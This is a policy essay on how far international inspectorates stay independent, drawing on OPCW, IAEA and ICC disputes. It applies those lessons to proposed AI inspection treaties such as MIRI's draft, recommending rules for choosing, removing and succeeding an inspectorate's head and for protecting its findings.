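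The memo shows what the company wanted, but the United States had only one vote among more than 130. Many developing countries had a good reason to choose Pachauri, since nobody from a developing country had chaired the panel before. If the aim was to soften the panel's findings, it failed, because under Pachauri the IPCC declared in 2007 that climate warming was "unequivocal". Hundreds of scientists draft the IPCC's reports and governments approve the summaries line by line, so changing the chair does little to change the findings.

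### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries people for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression. The United States, China, Russia and Israel are not among its 125 members. The court claims jurisdiction over crimes committed on a member's territory, regardless of the suspect's nationality. On that basis it has investigated Americans over Afghanistan and issued warrants for Israeli leaders over Gaza.

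In September 2020 the first Trump administration sanctioned the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, and a senior colleague. President Biden lifted those sanctions in April 2021. That September her successor, Karim Khan, announced that the Afghanistan investigation would concentrate on the Taliban and Islamic State and give less priority to alleged American crimes. He cited limited resources, which may have been the whole reason, but the decision also gave Washington the result it had wanted.

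The second Trump administration went much further, under an executive order of 6 February 2025. Most of the dates below come from National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself*.

| Date | Added to the sanctions list |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Chief prosecutor Karim Khan |
| 5 June 2025 | Four judges |
| 20 August 2025 | Two judges, both deputy prosecutors |
| 18 December 2025 | Two judges |
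| 18 August 2026 | The court's president, Tomoko Akane of Japan, and a senior trial lawyer |
| 9 October 2026 | The court itself |

By August 2026, nine of the court's 18 judges were under US sanctions, according to AP's *ICC slams US decision to sanction the court’s president* (2026). The sanctions freeze these officials' US assets and bar them and their families from entering the country. They also disrupt life outside the United States, because few companies want trouble with the US Treasury. The Canadian judge Kimberly Prost lost her credit cards, and Amazon's voice assistant Alexa stopped responding to her.

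The October order banned Americans from almost all dealings with the court. The Treasury issued licences for some transactions at the same time. The main one covers members' contributions, salaries and rent and expires on 7 April 2027, and another covers software and telecommunications. The court has still replaced Microsoft products with open-source ones and paid staff part of their salaries in advance, and diplomats are looking for a bank, perhaps the European Central Bank, to hold its money. Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions* takes these details from the news site JusticeInfo.

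The annual meeting of the International Criminal Court's member states was due to take place in New York, but in September its organisers moved it to The Hague because sanctioned officials might have been unable to attend, according to Libnanews' *CPI* (2026). The director of the court's victims' fund also told AP that a project to give victims medical care is more than a year behind because a partner organisation pulled out (*Under sanctions from Washington, the International Criminal Court holds its annual meeting*).

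Washington has a serious legal objection to the court trying its soldiers, because it never ratified the court's treaty. It promised not to interfere with officials of the OPCW and the IAEA, but made no such promise for the court's. Still, the sanctions punish judges personally for their rulings, and Washington has attached conditions. Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026) reports that the State Department said the 180-day licence would give member states time to show "meaningful progress" on American concerns. "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC," Secretary of State Marco Rubio said, according to ETV Bharat's *US Hits International Criminal Court With Sweeping Sanctions* (2026).

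Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026) reports that some members are considering concessions, including exempting heads of state and removing jurisdiction over citizens of non-member countries. It argues that the American demands would let Washington decide whom the court can prosecute. Changing the treaty takes a two-thirds vote followed by ratification, and JusticeInfo expects no vote before December 2027, eight months after the licence expires.

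The judges have not given way so far. The Israeli warrants were still outstanding in November 2026, Akane told the UN General Assembly (Yeni Şafak's *ICC chief says US sanctions seek to 'obstruct course of justice'*). Seven countries have announced in the past year that they are leaving the court. Chad cited the United States, but it is unclear how many of the others acted under American pressure. Functional immunity does not protect the judges from sanctions, so three of them have sued the US government in US courts (MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*). Human Rights Watch and three other groups filed a separate suit in August (Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions 2 More International Criminal Court Officials*, 2026).

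### How far the contrast holds

In these cases the United States publicly vetoed, replaced and sanctioned people, while China refused access, stalled and complained about a text. There are too many exceptions to treat this as a difference in national style.

China has also acted openly against individuals. In 1981 it vetoed a third term for UN Secretary-General Kurt Waldheim 16 times. In 2018 it detained Meng Hongwei, a Chinese vice-minister and the president of Interpol, the international police organisation, while he was visiting China. Interpol received his resignation within days of his disappearance becoming public. A Chinese court later sentenced him to more than 13 years in prison for bribery. No American campaign removed anyone so quickly, though Meng's Interpol post was largely ceremonial and the charges may have been true. In March 2021 China sanctioned European politicians and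 scholars who had criticised it over Xinjiang.

The United States has worked quietly. For example, it approached Brazil about Bustani long before it asked for a vote. It also restricts inspectors' access on its own territory. The law Congress passed in 1998 to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis.

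A better explanation is that each government uses the leverage it has. The United States controls the dollar, pays a large share of most budgets and hosts the UN, while China controls the markets, laboratories and camps that investigators wanted to see. If so, their methods could change if their positions change. China now pays about 20 percent of the UN's regular budget, close to the American share of 22 percent, so it too could hurt an organisation by paying late. And American companies would hold much of the evidence that an AI inspectorate needed.

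The two governments also agree more than their methods suggest. On 19 November 2026 Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump declared in Shenzhen that the ICC "and other similar bodies must not abuse their jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Full text* (2026). JNS's *Trump, Xi and Putin issue ‘peace declaration’ at historic summit* notes that they did not say what they would do about such abuse. An official who annoyed all three governments could not count on the kind of split between governments that protected Hans Blix in 2003.

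### Do independence rules predict independence?

A few famous cases cannot show whether formal protections usually work, because disputes attract more attention than uneventful terms in office. Statistical studies, by contrast, compare many organisations.

In *Beyond Institutional Design* (International Organization, 2017), the political scientist Ranjit Lall asked why some international organisations perform better than others. He argued that states using organisations for narrow national ends are a bigger problem than the one commonly blamed, officials escaping control and pursuing their own interests. Bodies with more autonomy from states should therefore perform better.

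He tested this on a little over 50 organisations. He measured performance using evaluations by donor governments, and surveyed staff to help measure how much freedom the organisations had in practice. Organisations with more freedom tended to perform better, but he argued that founding rules could not guarantee this freedom. Organisations were freer when they had firm alliances with outside groups, such as charities or businesses, and when their work was too technical for governments to follow closely. He also compared UN food agencies in detail to see how this happened.

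Lall's data come from a single point in time, so the causation could run the other way, with governments leaving organisations alone because they are successful. The scores come from donors, who may rate an organisation highly because they like what it does. Donors mostly evaluate bodies that spend aid money, and an inspectorate has fewer natural allies than these bodies do. Governments can also care just as much about an inspectorate's results when its work is extremely technical.

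Studies of national institutions have found similar results. Maggetti (2007) studied 16 Western European regulators and found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) compared central banks in 72 countries. Legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where the rate at which governors lost their jobs was more informative. This suggests that legal protection works where governments already tend to obey the law, so it may do little for a body that has to inspect great powers.

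Rules do matter, since the rules for counting votes decided Bustani's dismissal and Yukiya Amano's election. But the promise not to influence officials covered Boutros-Ghali, Bustani and ElBaradei, so it cannot explain why only ElBaradei kept his post.

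## Proposals for an international AI inspectorate, 2023–2026

No international organisation has the power to inspect how companies or governments develop advanced AI. In December 2026 there is a dialogue between the United States and China, a UN panel of scientists, and voluntary promises by American companies. Several researchers have proposed stronger measures, and one group has drafted a treaty that specifies who would appoint and dismiss the head of an inspectorate.

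### What exists so far

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on what the Trump administration calls "super intelligence". The White House said they would take place by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who met Vice Premier He Lifeng to set up the dialogue, leads the American side (Mint, *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*). In November Bessent said the two governments were creating a channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. He also expected them to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

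Each government chooses its own people for these talks. Public statements did not specify who would staff the warning channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). As of 17 November, the talks had not yet taken place. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought the channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps from existing AI safety institutes. He said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report incidents.

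Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the meeting included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

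The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The Secretary-General proposes the panel's 40 members and the Assembly appoints them, so no single state can veto a scientist. But the panel only assesses existing research and cannot carry out inspections.

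The companies' promises give outsiders more access, but on weaker terms. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. The companies would presumably hire their own auditors. Earlier that month, Anthropic had committed to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. These evaluators have less protection than José Bustani had at the OPCW, because the company that invites them can presumably withdraw the invitation.

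### From the IAEA model to a draft treaty

In 2023 the usual model for an AI inspectorate was the IAEA. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, supported a similar body for AI. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) noted that few concrete drafts existed and offered a draft moratorium on dangerous AI development. The draft borrowed from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

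Later proposals gave the United States and China a larger role. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a 2025 plan by Robinson (not the Piers Robinson of the Douma dispute) for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. The UN would convene it, but the United States and China would start negotiating immediately so that it could exist by 2028.

The draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that believes AI far more capable than humans would probably cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, call their text an illustration and admit that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it. The treaty would ban training any AI model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, a limit some 2025 models already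 exceeded. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval. Inspectors would monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Two organs would run the system. An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would decide by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under a Director-General would act as the secretariat.

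| | OPCW | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the head | The Council recommends by two-thirds of 41 members, the Conference appoints | The United States and China, by consensus |
| Term | Four years, renewable once | Four years, renewable once |
| Early removal | No clause | The Executive Council can recall the head |
| Inspection of a suspected site | Goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council vote to stop it | Goes ahead only if the Executive Council agrees by consensus |
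| Who pays | All members | Members of the Executive Council |

Scher and colleagues compare their Executive Council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, but the resemblance is slight because the Board has 35 members and no vetoes.

Under the draft, neither power could apparently recall the Director-General on its own, because the Council's "proactive" decisions require consensus. A head who angered only Washington would therefore be safer than Bustani was in 2002, but one who angered both governments would have no protection. The article that creates the post lists no grounds for recall and provides for no hearing, so the Council could dismiss a head for the kind of vague "lack of confidence" that the ILO tribunal rejected in Bustani's case. It also omits the promise in the IAEA and OPCW texts that governments will not try to influence the head.

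Renewal is a bigger problem. Either of the two governments with a veto could refuse a second term, so a Director-General who wanted one would have to keep both content for four years. Rafael Grossi has had a similar problem with the five permanent members of the Security Council, though he was seeking a different job. Here, the two governments would also be the main ones under inspection.

The money would come from the same two governments. If they paid equal shares, either could remove half the budget by not paying. That would be more than twice the share of the OPCW's budget that the United States reportedly threatened to withhold in 2002.

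### Who could inspect, and who would see the results

Under the draft, governments would accept continuous checks at declared computing sites, without a vote each time. The Technical Body would choose the methods, but each member of the Executive Council could veto any of its decisions. If delay would be dangerous, the Director-General could lower a limit on computing power immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both powers approved it.

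Secret sites would be harder to inspect. The MIRI draft would let any country on its Council, including the United States and China, block an inspection of a suspected site on that country's territory. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless 31 of the 41 members of the OPCW's Council vote to stop it. The MIRI draft would also require the inspected government to approve the inspectors.

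Many inspectors would represent governments. A training run that needed approval could begin only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site had both agreed in writing. The two countries would also interview AI researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. This is closer to two rivals inspecting each other than to inspection by an international staff like the IAEA's.

The draft protects findings better than it protects the Director-General. The Technical Body would have to pass everything it learned to both powers and could not "filter or withhold information" from them. A Director-General could not hide a result from Beijing to please Washington, and managers could hardly leave out an inconvenient expert opinion the way the OPCW did in its Douma report. Other members would get less, because the Council would choose which states to invite to its discussions and could share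 sensitive information with those it invited.

This openness between the two powers could endanger whistleblowers. If a Chinese engineer reported a hidden data centre to the Technical Body, the rule on passing everything to both powers would seem to require sharing the report with Beijing. The draft allows anonymous reports and permits disclosure of an informant's identity only when strictly necessary, but a detailed report can identify its source without a name. The draft would need to specify whether the sharing rule or the protection of informants takes precedence.

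Disputes and alleged violations would go to a separate procedure. To simplify these cases, the draft would define any unauthorised AI development that broke the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. Inspectors would only have to show that somebody had exceeded a limit. As long as everyone accepts the limits, this avoids the confusion between a breach and a weapons programme that John Carlson complained of at the IAEA.

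### Checking compliance without seeing secrets

Harack, Trager and colleagues, including Aaron Scher of MIRI and the political scientist Ranjit Lall, examined how AI agreements could be checked in practice in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which led the work, describes the ideal as proving to one government that another is following the rules while both keep their most important secrets. A summary of the same title by IAPS, a think tank whose staff contributed, notes that the report makes pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. The report still finds workable ways to verify some agreements, although detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices face severe political difficulties.

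Keeping secrets would make disputed findings harder to defend. In 2003 Hans Blix and Mohamed ElBaradei could defend their findings on Iraq with evidence they presented in public. An AI inspectorate might know that a company had broken a limit but be unable to show the company's training code to anyone else. Outsiders would then have to trust the inspectors, and accusations of bias could easily discredit them.

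Some work from 2026 also focuses on methods. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, compares each of the IAEA's tools with the needs of AI governance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests that the OPCW's control of the ingredients for chemical weapons is a good precedent for controlling AI chips. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) comes closer to the question of independence. It rates the IAEA's legitimacy as adequate but argues that this legitimacy weakens whenever great powers dominate the politics around the agency's results.

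### How AI differs from nuclear and chemical weapons

The IAEA and the OPCW have had their hardest cases in countries such as Iraq, Iran and Syria, but an AI inspectorate would have to start with the United States and China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that in early 2025 the United States hosted about 75 percent of the computing power in a sample of the world's AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent. The sample covered only a minority of such machines, and companies have built a great deal since, so the current shares may be different.

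A few companies dominate the supply of advanced chips. Scher and colleagues reported in late 2025 that TSMC of Taiwan made about 90 percent of the most advanced processors used in AI chips. A Dutch company, ASML, was the only maker of a machine needed to produce them, and two or three companies dominated the supply of specialised memory. An inspectorate could use records from a few factories to count the chips in existence and perhaps detect missing ones. This concentration would also give some smaller countries influence over the agreement. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits IAEA inspectors under an arrangement with the United States, and the MIRI draft proposes a similar arrangement for AI.

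An AI inspectorate would mainly inspect companies. OPCW inspectors already visit private chemical plants, but AI companies also employ most of the people qualified to inspect them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. An Amazon executive thought that fewer than 150 people could be trusted with a very large budget to build a leading model. An inspectorate would probably have to recruit from the companies it inspected, and some of its staff would expect to return to them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* warns that industry could capture an AI regulator, so that the regulator served the companies it was supposed to control.

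Inspectors might depend on these companies for models too. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that a nuclear inspector can measure uranium without being as capable as the country under inspection, but that an inspector can't test what an AI system can do in the same way. Inspectors might need an advanced model to test another one, and a government or company could refuse to supply it. The United States already restricts who may use the best chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that in November 2026 the United States tightened its limits on China's access, including access to chips that Chinese users rent in overseas data centres.

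The MIRI draft partly avoids this dependence by limiting computing power instead of capabilities. Counting chips and operations is more like weighing uranium than assessing capabilities is. But the draft relies on the two powers' intelligence agencies to find hidden sites, and a head who doubted their information might have no other source. UNMOVIC, by contrast, received intelligence from several governments and could check some of it by inspecting sites.

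Findings from AI inspections may also lose their value quickly. Grossi's 2025 report on Iran still mattered even though it dealt partly with a programme that had ended in the early 2000s. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given AI capability to a third every year. At that rate, after two years a developer could match a model at the treaty's limit with about a ninth of the computing power. An inspector could then truthfully report that nobody had exceeded the limit while models became more dangerous. The draft would restrict the research behind these improvements, but somebody would still have to judge when the limits were out of date. That technical judgement would have large commercial and military consequences, and under the draft either power could overrule it.

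### Would the two powers accept an independent body?

Sceptics have a strong case in current politics. Bessent said in November 2026 that the United States "must stay ahead" and described its laboratories' lead as its best protection, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026). VOA reported that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September summit's modest results might be close to the most that the US–China relationship allowed. China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, so it also has a reason to avoid limits.

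On this view, the two powers would accept an inspectorate only if they controlled it, and might prefer to inspect each other without one. American and Soviet inspectors did so under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, visiting each other's sites for 13 years without an international secretariat. The MIRI draft would address much of the sceptics' concern, since each power would keep its own verification effort and a veto over the shared one. If two governments that distrust everybody else can see the evidence for themselves, an independent Director-General may add little for either.

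The best reply is that the United States and China would need other countries to accept limits and inspections too. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only those two stopped, the next closest developer would reach their level in a couple of years. The other countries could reasonably ask for proof that the two powers were obeying the rules, and a private assurance from Washington and Beijing would not be very convincing. Scher and colleagues expect the two powers' influence, and sanctions if necessary, to bring in most other states, but coercion would be a poor way to get honest cooperation from the countries that make the chips.

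The missile treaty also shows a weakness of mutual inspection. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a banned missile, which Russia denied, and no neutral inspectorate could examine the evidence and report what it found. The same could happen if Washington accused Beijing of hiding a data centre. An independent finding might not save the agreement, but other governments could base their response on it rather than on the two rivals' claims.

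The sceptics are probably right that the United States and China will not soon accept inspectors they cannot control, since Trump and Xi have not put even their understanding on military AI in writing. But both countries belong to the OPCW, where neither can veto the choice of its head, so their refusal need not be permanent.

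## Rules that could protect an AI inspectorate's head and findings

Many past disputes over inspectorates began with a gap in the rules. The Chemical Weapons Convention did not specify whether members could dismiss a Director-General mid-term, and no rule stopped the head of the IAEA from running for a job that requires Russian, Chinese and American consent. An AI treaty could fill such gaps in advance. Some of the rules it might use are already in force elsewhere, so there is evidence on how they work. The rest are inferred from past cases, and nobody has tried them at an inspectorate.

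### Choosing the head

An independent committee, perhaps of judges and scientists, could interview candidates and send member countries a list of five qualified people. The countries would then choose the head by a two-thirds vote, and no single country could veto the choice.

The voting rule is well tested. The OPCW has appointed five heads without giving any member a veto, and the United States and China have both remained members. If the Security Council had chosen its chief inspector for Iraq this way in 2000, Russia, China and France could not have stopped Rolf Ekeus, because blocking him would have required votes from six of the 15 members.

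It is less clear that a screening committee would help. Candidates for UN Secretary-General already submit a vision statement, a CV and details of their campaign funding, and take part in public webcasts, according to the United Nations' *Selection and Appointment of the Next Secretary-General*. But the permanent members of the Security Council can still reject any of them in secret. In Arab News' *Why the world is still waiting for its next UN secretary-general*, Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group said they "unfortunately hold all the cards".

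Large states would also lobby over who sits on the committee, and one with enough allies could still gather the third of the votes needed to block a candidate. Commercial arbitration offers a partial remedy, since each side can often strike names from a list of arbitrators without giving a reason. If the United States and China could each strike one of the five names, each could exclude the candidate it most opposed. At least three names would remain, and neither government could refuse to agree until its favourite was chosen.

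A full veto can lead to the choice of the least objectionable candidate, who may not be the best inspector. In 1981 China kept vetoing Kurt Waldheim for UN Secretary-General, and the United States blocked Salim Ahmed Salim of Tanzania. Arab News recounts that the Security Council's president, Olara Otunnu, finally persuaded both men to withdraw and used a straw poll to find someone no major power would veto.

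### One long term, and no campaign for the next post

A head who serves a single term of seven to nine years never needs governments' votes for reappointment. If Mohamed ElBaradei had received one seven-year term in 1997, it would have ended before the Board had to decide in 2005 whether to reappoint him. He would also have judged the American evidence on Iraq without reappointment at stake, although he seems to have judged it independently anyway.

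A long term protects a head from the members' votes but not from other pressure. The prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) serves nine years, and the United States sanctioned Karim Khan less than halfway through his term. Members may also have to keep a poor choice for most of a decade, and a head who cannot seek a second term has more reason to look for another job, as Rafael Grossi has done.

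The treaty could therefore bar the head, while in office and for a few years afterwards, from seeking any post that needs the consent of the United States or China. The bar should also cover jobs at companies that the inspectorate inspects.

An inspectorate cannot tell the Security Council whom to choose, so it needs to enforce the bar with a penalty it controls. The simplest penalty is to treat a declaration of candidacy as a resignation. Under that rule, Grossi would have had to choose in August 2025 between leading the IAEA and running for UN Secretary-General. Once a head has left office, the organisation can do little to enforce the bar except stop paying their pension.

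Neither the IAEA nor the OPCW has tried such a bar. It would deter some ambitious candidates, and a generous pension might not change their minds. Governments could also get around it by making private promises or offering a well-paid position that requires no vote. Still, the bar would have prevented the most visible conflict of interest at the IAEA in recent years.

### Removal for cause

In José Bustani's case, the ILO Administrative Tribunal suggested that members might dismiss a head for grave misconduct if an independent body first heard the defence. A treaty could list the grounds for dismissal, set up a panel of judges before any dispute arose, and allow a vote only if the panel found the charge proved. Under such a rule, the United States would have had to choose which of its thirty complaints to prove in 2002. Judging by what American auditors later found, it could probably have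 proved weak budgeting but nothing more serious.

The ICC came close to testing such a procedure in 2026. A female aide accused Khan of sexual misconduct, which he denies, and UN investigators reported evidence of non-consensual sexual contact. Three judges selected by the member states then reviewed more than 5,000 pages and concluded that the findings "do not establish misconduct or breach of duty" (WTOP News, *Judges say ICC prosecutor in sexual misconduct inquiry can potentially resume work*, 2026). The judges applied the criminal standard of proof, beyond a reasonable doubt, and their advice was not binding.

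A committee of diplomats disagreed with the judges and recommended dismissal, according to Prothom Alo's *International Criminal Court members dismiss prosecutor Khan over sexual misconduct allegation*. On 24 July the members removed Khan by secret ballot. Ynetnews' *ICC removes prosecutor who sought Netanyahu arrest warrant* reports 82 votes in favour, 13 against and 15 abstentions.

The governments may have been right. The criminal standard of proof is high for deciding whether somebody should keep a job, and the judges complained that the investigators had not said which witnesses they believed. But the governments also repeatedly had to create new rules during the case, WTOP News reported. At the final session Sierra Leone proposed making removal harder, according to WXXI News' *ICC member states vote to remove chief prosecutor Karim Khan* (2026), but its motion failed. When governments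 write the rules during a case, either side can tailor them to the person accused. An AI treaty should settle the standard of proof and the choice of judges before the first head takes office, and make the panel's conclusion binding.

Khan had sought an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, and the United States welcomed his removal. The vote to remove him was secret, so nobody can tell how much politics influenced it. But the United States gained little, because the warrant stayed in force and only the court's judges can withdraw it. An inspectorate could protect its findings in a similar way by barring a new head from withdrawing a predecessor's finding without new evidence and the approval of outside reviewers. A government would then have less to gain from replacing the head.

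Such a procedure is slow. Khan was removed 21 months after the allegations became public, and he spent the last 14 of those months on leave or under suspension. A government could also avoid the procedure by privately urging a head to resign, as the United States first did with Bustani.

### The 2002 vote under four rules

Even with a panel, members need a rule for the final vote. The OPCW's record of Bustani's dismissal lists 48 votes in favour, seven against and 43 abstentions, when the organisation had 145 members. The 48 votes were more than two-thirds of those cast for or against, but they would have fallen short under a rule requiring a majority of all members.

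| Rule for dismissal | Votes needed | Result with 48 in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of yes and no votes (the rule in force) | 37 of 55 | Passes |
| Two-thirds of yes votes, no votes and abstentions | 66 of 98 | Fails by 18 |
| Majority of all members | 73 of 145 | Fails by 25 |
| Two-thirds of all members | 97 of 145 | Fails by 49 |

Bustani would have kept his post under any of the other three rules if every government had voted the same way, but many would have voted differently. In 2002 a state that disliked the dismissal but did not want to quarrel with Washington could abstain without affecting the count. Under the other rules an abstention has the same effect as a no, so the United States would have pressed the abstainers much harder. It could also have sought support from the 47 members that neither voted nor abstained, most of which did not attend the session.

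Two cases offer some evidence on stricter rules. A month before Bustani's removal, the United States needed two-thirds of all members of the OPCW's Executive Council to pass a no-confidence motion against him, and it got only 17 of 41. The comparison is imperfect because that motion only called on Bustani to resign. The ICC requires a majority of all its members to remove a prosecutor, which meant 63 of 125 in Khan's case, and the motion got 82. So this rule does not prevent a removal when many governments consider the charge serious. Requiring two-thirds of all members would have meant 84 votes, and the motion would have failed by two.

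A majority of all members seems enough to dismiss the head if an independent panel has already found the charge proved. Without a panel, two-thirds of all members is safer. The treaty should also limit the vote to members who were eligible on the day somebody proposed the dismissal. Nobody could then gain votes by paying other countries' overdue fees, as Brazilian newspapers accused the United States of doing in 2002.

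### A treaty with twelve members

These rules work differently in a small organisation. Suppose an AI treaty has 12 members: the United States and five allies, China and two partners, and three unaligned countries. Suppose also that each bloc votes together.

| Rule for dismissal | Votes needed | What the American bloc needs besides its own six votes |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of yes and no votes | 8 if everyone votes, 6 if three abstain | Two unaligned votes, or three abstentions |
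| Majority of all members | 7 | One unaligned vote |
| Two-thirds of all members | 8 | Two unaligned votes |
| Three-quarters of all members | 9 | All three unaligned votes |

If the three unaligned countries abstained under the OPCW's rule, the American bloc could dismiss the head by six votes to three. The Chinese bloc could not dismiss the head under any of these rules, even with all three unaligned countries on its side, because the vote would be tied six to six. China would notice this before signing and would probably ask for a veto.

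A better rule would require at least one vote from each of the three groups to dismiss the head. Either power's group could then protect a head whom the other wanted to remove. But a group could also protect a head who had done it favours, so the requirement should lapse once a panel finds that the head committed serious misconduct.

The same requirement would do harm if it applied to appointing the head, because each group could block every candidate until the others accepted one friendly to it. Instead, each group could strike one name from a list of seven, and the members could draw lots among the remaining four. Governments would hate to leave the choice to chance, and the committee would have to be sure that everyone on its list could do the job. But if the members chose by a two-thirds vote instead, the American bloc could pick the head every time with the help of any two unaligned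 countries.

Real allies are less obedient than those in this example. No ally joined the American campaign against ElBaradei in 2005. Still, a small treaty should not depend on allies showing that independence again, and admitting more unaligned countries would make both powers' blocs less important.

### Who takes over, and whether one person should lead

The UN Charter does not say what happens if a Secretary-General's term ends before governments agree on a successor (Massoud, 2026, *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres's successor?*). Diplomats have considered extending António Guterres's term or asking another official to stand in. Both options face procedural obstacles, according to *Cuộc đua Tổng Thư ký Liên hợp quốc bế tắc* (Báo Gia Lai, 2026), which relays a Reuters report. If the head of an AI inspectorate left before governments agreed on a successor, a government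 that expected an unwelcome report could benefit from the vacancy and prolong it by refusing to agree on anybody.

To prevent this, the treaty could name a deputy who takes over at once with full powers. At the ICC, Khan's two deputies ran his office from May 2025 and stayed in charge after his removal, according to SunStar's *ICC removes chief prosecutor Karim Khan* (2026), and members do not expect to elect a new prosecutor before 2027.

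A government may be more willing to dismiss the head if it prefers the deputy who would take over. When the OPCW dismissed Bustani in 2002, the acting head was John Gee of Australia, which had voted for the dismissal. The deputy should therefore go through the same selection as the head. An acting head should not be allowed to stand for the permanent post, because they would be asking governments for votes while reporting on them. Cornel Feruță did so as acting head of the IAEA in 2019.

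A board of several commissioners would be harder to remove than one person. If there were five, and three had to sign each finding, a government would have to win over or replace three people. But having more commissioners would not protect against some forms of pressure. An independent panel of three led the body that investigated chemical attacks in Syria, and Russia ended the body's mandate without removing any of the panel's members. By August 2026, the United States had sanctioned half of the ICC's judges.

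The United States and China would probably each demand a seat on a board, and commissioners might come to speak for their governments. A board would also be slow to decide what to do when a company refuses to let inspectors in. One compromise would be to have a single head run the inspections and a three-member panel, with no American or Chinese citizens, approve the findings, though this is a guess about what would work.

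### A standing mandate and a fixed date

A standing mandate is the best tested of the rules that protect findings. Russia shut down the UN's investigation of chemical attacks in Syria by vetoing its renewal. The OPCW's members took over the task in 2018 without setting an end date, and Russia has not been able to stop it since.

Opponents can still target the inspectorate's budget, as they did with the OPCW's for 2019. An AI treaty could keep the previous year's budget in force whenever members fail to agree on a new one. It should also make inspections mandatory. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that the IAEA's Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, is voluntary, so the most worrying states can decline the most intrusive inspections.

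It is reasonable to review an AI inspectorate's mandate regularly, since AI changes faster than chemical weapons do. Members could review the inspection methods every two years and keep the old ones in force until they agreed on new ones. If they failed to agree, inspections would continue with outdated methods.

A fixed publication date would stop a head from holding back a report under pressure. For example, the inspected government could have 30 days to comment on a draft, and the report would come out on day 60 whether or not the government had commented. Under this rule, Michelle Bachelet could not have waited until the last minutes of her term to publish her report on Xinjiang. A head could also answer a complaint about suspicious timing, like Iran's against Grossi, by showing that the date was fixed in advance.

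Deadlines also have drawbacks. Inspectors who are not ready may call a case inconclusive when another month would have settled it, and a government could delay access until the deadline had passed. The report should therefore record every refusal or delay of access. The public version could be as short as a page, stating which limit the inspectors checked, whether somebody had exceeded it and how sure they were of the finding. A version that short would reveal less about companies' secrets.

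### Who states the finding, and who may disagree

The treaty should let the secretariat state whether anyone has broken a limit and leave governments to vote only on the response. The OPCW already works this way when it names the users of chemical weapons in Syria. At the IAEA, the Board also votes on whether a breach has occurred, which allowed ElBaradei to describe Iran's breaches without calling them non-compliance. If that judgement had clearly been his, he would have had to make it or explain why he did not, and John Carlson's complaint would have been much weaker.

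A head would lose some room for diplomacy under this rule, because a plain finding can provoke sanctions during talks. A secretariat also can't prevent governments from accepting a finding and doing nothing, as the Security Council did in 2016 when investigators blamed Syrian forces for three attacks.

The Douma dispute suggests that inspectors need a proper way to disagree. Any inspector who worked on a case could attach a signed dissent to the report, with reasons, and the lead investigators would have to answer it. Outside scientists with access to the full file would then review the disagreement. Under these rules, member states would have seen the German toxicologists' opinion in 2019, and Ian Henderson and Brendan Whelan would have had less reason to go outside the organisation.

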